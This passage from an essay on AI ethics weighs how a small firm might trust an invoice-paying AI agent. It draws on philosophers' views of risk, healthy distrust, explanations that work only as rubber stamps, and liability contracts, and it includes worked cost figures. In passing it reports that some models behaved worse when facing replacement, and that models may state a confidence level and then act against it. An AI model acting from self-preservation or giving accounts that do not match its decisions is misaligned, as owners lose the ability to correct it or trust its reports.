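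The seller of the invoice agent could offer a similar menu. One setting might hold 20 genuine invoices a month and let through one fraudulent invoice every ten years, while another might hold two a month and let through one fraudulent invoice every four years. The owner could choose between them without knowing any theory of risk.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a developer who doesn't know what a user wants should assume the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who finds that the rear seatbelts in a shared car are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need it to mend the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this gives more weight to losses than to missed gains, and so assumes the risk aversion that is in dispute. Another difficulty is that caution on the owner's behalf may create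 a risk for someone else. In the invoice example, when the agent holds back a genuine invoice to protect the owner's money, a haulier has to wait to be paid.

### People who never chose the agent

The haulier did not choose the agent or its settings. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to describe positions like his. People run a risk when harm may follow from their own decision, and face a danger when it may come from outside. The owner runs a risk by using the agent, while the haulier faces a danger. Luhmann connected trust only with risks that people choose to run, so on his view it makes little sense to ask the haulier to trust the agent.

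Paaßen and colleagues argue that people in this position may be right to distrust a system that passes every technical test. They imagine a health insurer that uses software to predict customers' illnesses and set their premiums. Independent agencies have certified the software, but a customer still has reason to be wary, because the insurer makes more money if the software overestimates her risk of illness. Better engineering would not remove her distrust, which is of how the company uses the software. The haulier could distrust an agent that holds his invoices for the same reason, since the joinery firm keeps its cash for longer.

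They call this attitude "healthy distrust" and describe it as partly rational and partly a feeling that something is wrong. It can exist alongside trust, because someone may trust a system with the task it was trained for and distrust it with anything else.

The main practical objection is that such distrust could delay useful systems for a long time, because it is unclear what evidence would remove a vague feeling. Paaßen and colleagues accept that the delay is a drawback, but think the record of discrimination and surveillance justifies it. They also admit that healthy distrust requires some experience or knowledge, and that people often can't act on it. A haulier who depends on the joinery firm for half his work will put up with its agent even if he distrusts it. He would probably gain more from a right to have a person look at any invoice held for over a week.

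### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

Whoever reviews a held invoice needs to know why the agent held it, and an explanation can be convincing without being true. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes "cybernetic" language, which gets someone to act, from "epistemic" language, which helps someone understand. He is most concerned about text that looks like an explanation but serves only to win approval. He cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

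Lumbroso considers an approval a rubber stamp if it would have been given whatever the facts were. He therefore proposes that the record of every important decision include the condition that would have reversed it. If the agent's note on the timber invoice reads only "Verified and paid", the owner has no way to test it. If the note instead reads "Paid because the account matches earlier payments; a new account would have meant holding it", she can give the same model the same invoice with a different account number, without showing it the note. If the model pays again, either the note did not describe how it decides or she left something that mattered out of the test.

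This test suits machines much better than people, because a bookkeeper would remember the invoice. It also compares what the agent writes with what it does, which fits the evidence that models may state a sensible level of confidence and then ignore it. But Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any real case. In his own projects, he checked ten conditions recorded this way, and all ten gave the cost of reversing the decision instead of what would have reversed it. A record like that for the timber merchant would include the £20,000 cost of a mistake, but not what would have stopped the payment.

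### What the five positions would advise

Hardly anyone in this dispute would advise the owner to let an agent send £20,000 to a new account based on an email, but they would disagree about what else she should do.

Ryan and Hatherley think that machines can be relied on but not trusted, so they would have her treat the agent as equipment. She should test it, cap its payments and apply the checking rule, without expecting it to look out for her. If a haulier who is short of cash asks for early payment, she should deal with him herself, because he is asking for good will, which the agent doesn't have.

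Nguyen, Taddeo and Ferrario define trust partly by what it saves the truster, so they would see more danger in the owner checking too much. Once tests put the agent's error rate safely below 0.74 per cent, she should stop checking ordinary invoices and, on Nguyen's account, stop wondering about them too. The arithmetic is the same as for Ryan. But if she stops checking and still worries about the invoices, she has gained only part of what she paid for. She would need to start asking questions again whenever the seller replaced the model.

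Bryson and Schneier would read the contract before the test results. Suppose one agent gets 1 invoice in 100 wrong, and its seller refunds 80 per cent of every loss. Another gets 1 in 200 wrong, but its seller refunds nothing. Without checks, errors by the first cost the owner £120 a month and errors by the second £300, so she should buy the less accurate one, provided its seller can pay. With the refund, each error costs her £60, and checking saves her money only when the error rate exceeds 3.7 per cent. But her suppliers would suffer twice as many mistakes, and the refunds would go to her. Liability law might give a supplier a claim against her firm, but few hauliers would sue a customer over a late payment.

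Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to pay AI systems is advice for developers, and a small firm can use little of it yet. The owner could tell the agent that it will lose something if it makes a mistake, but many models barely respond to stated penalties, and some have behaved worse when they faced replacement. She can, however, use her contract with the seller to tie its losses to hers. If the seller owes her £50 for an error it reports within a day and £500 for one she discovers herself, it has a reason to look for errors and tell her about them.

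The sharpest disagreement is over the few invoices that look odd. Suppose tests show that the agent gets 1 in 200 of these wrong and a bookkeeper gets 1 in 100 wrong. Ryan and Nguyen could both accept giving them to the agent. Haugeland and Smith would keep the bookkeeper, because they think such cases need someone who cares whether the answer is right, and because the tests contain only the kinds of oddity that somebody had thought of. On those kinds, the bookkeeper makes twice as many mistakes, and caring doesn't make up for that. On kinds the tests leave out, the owner has no error rate for either of them. She could let the agent decide the familiar cases and pass on the rest, but that works only if it recognises when a case is unfamiliar, which she would also have to test.
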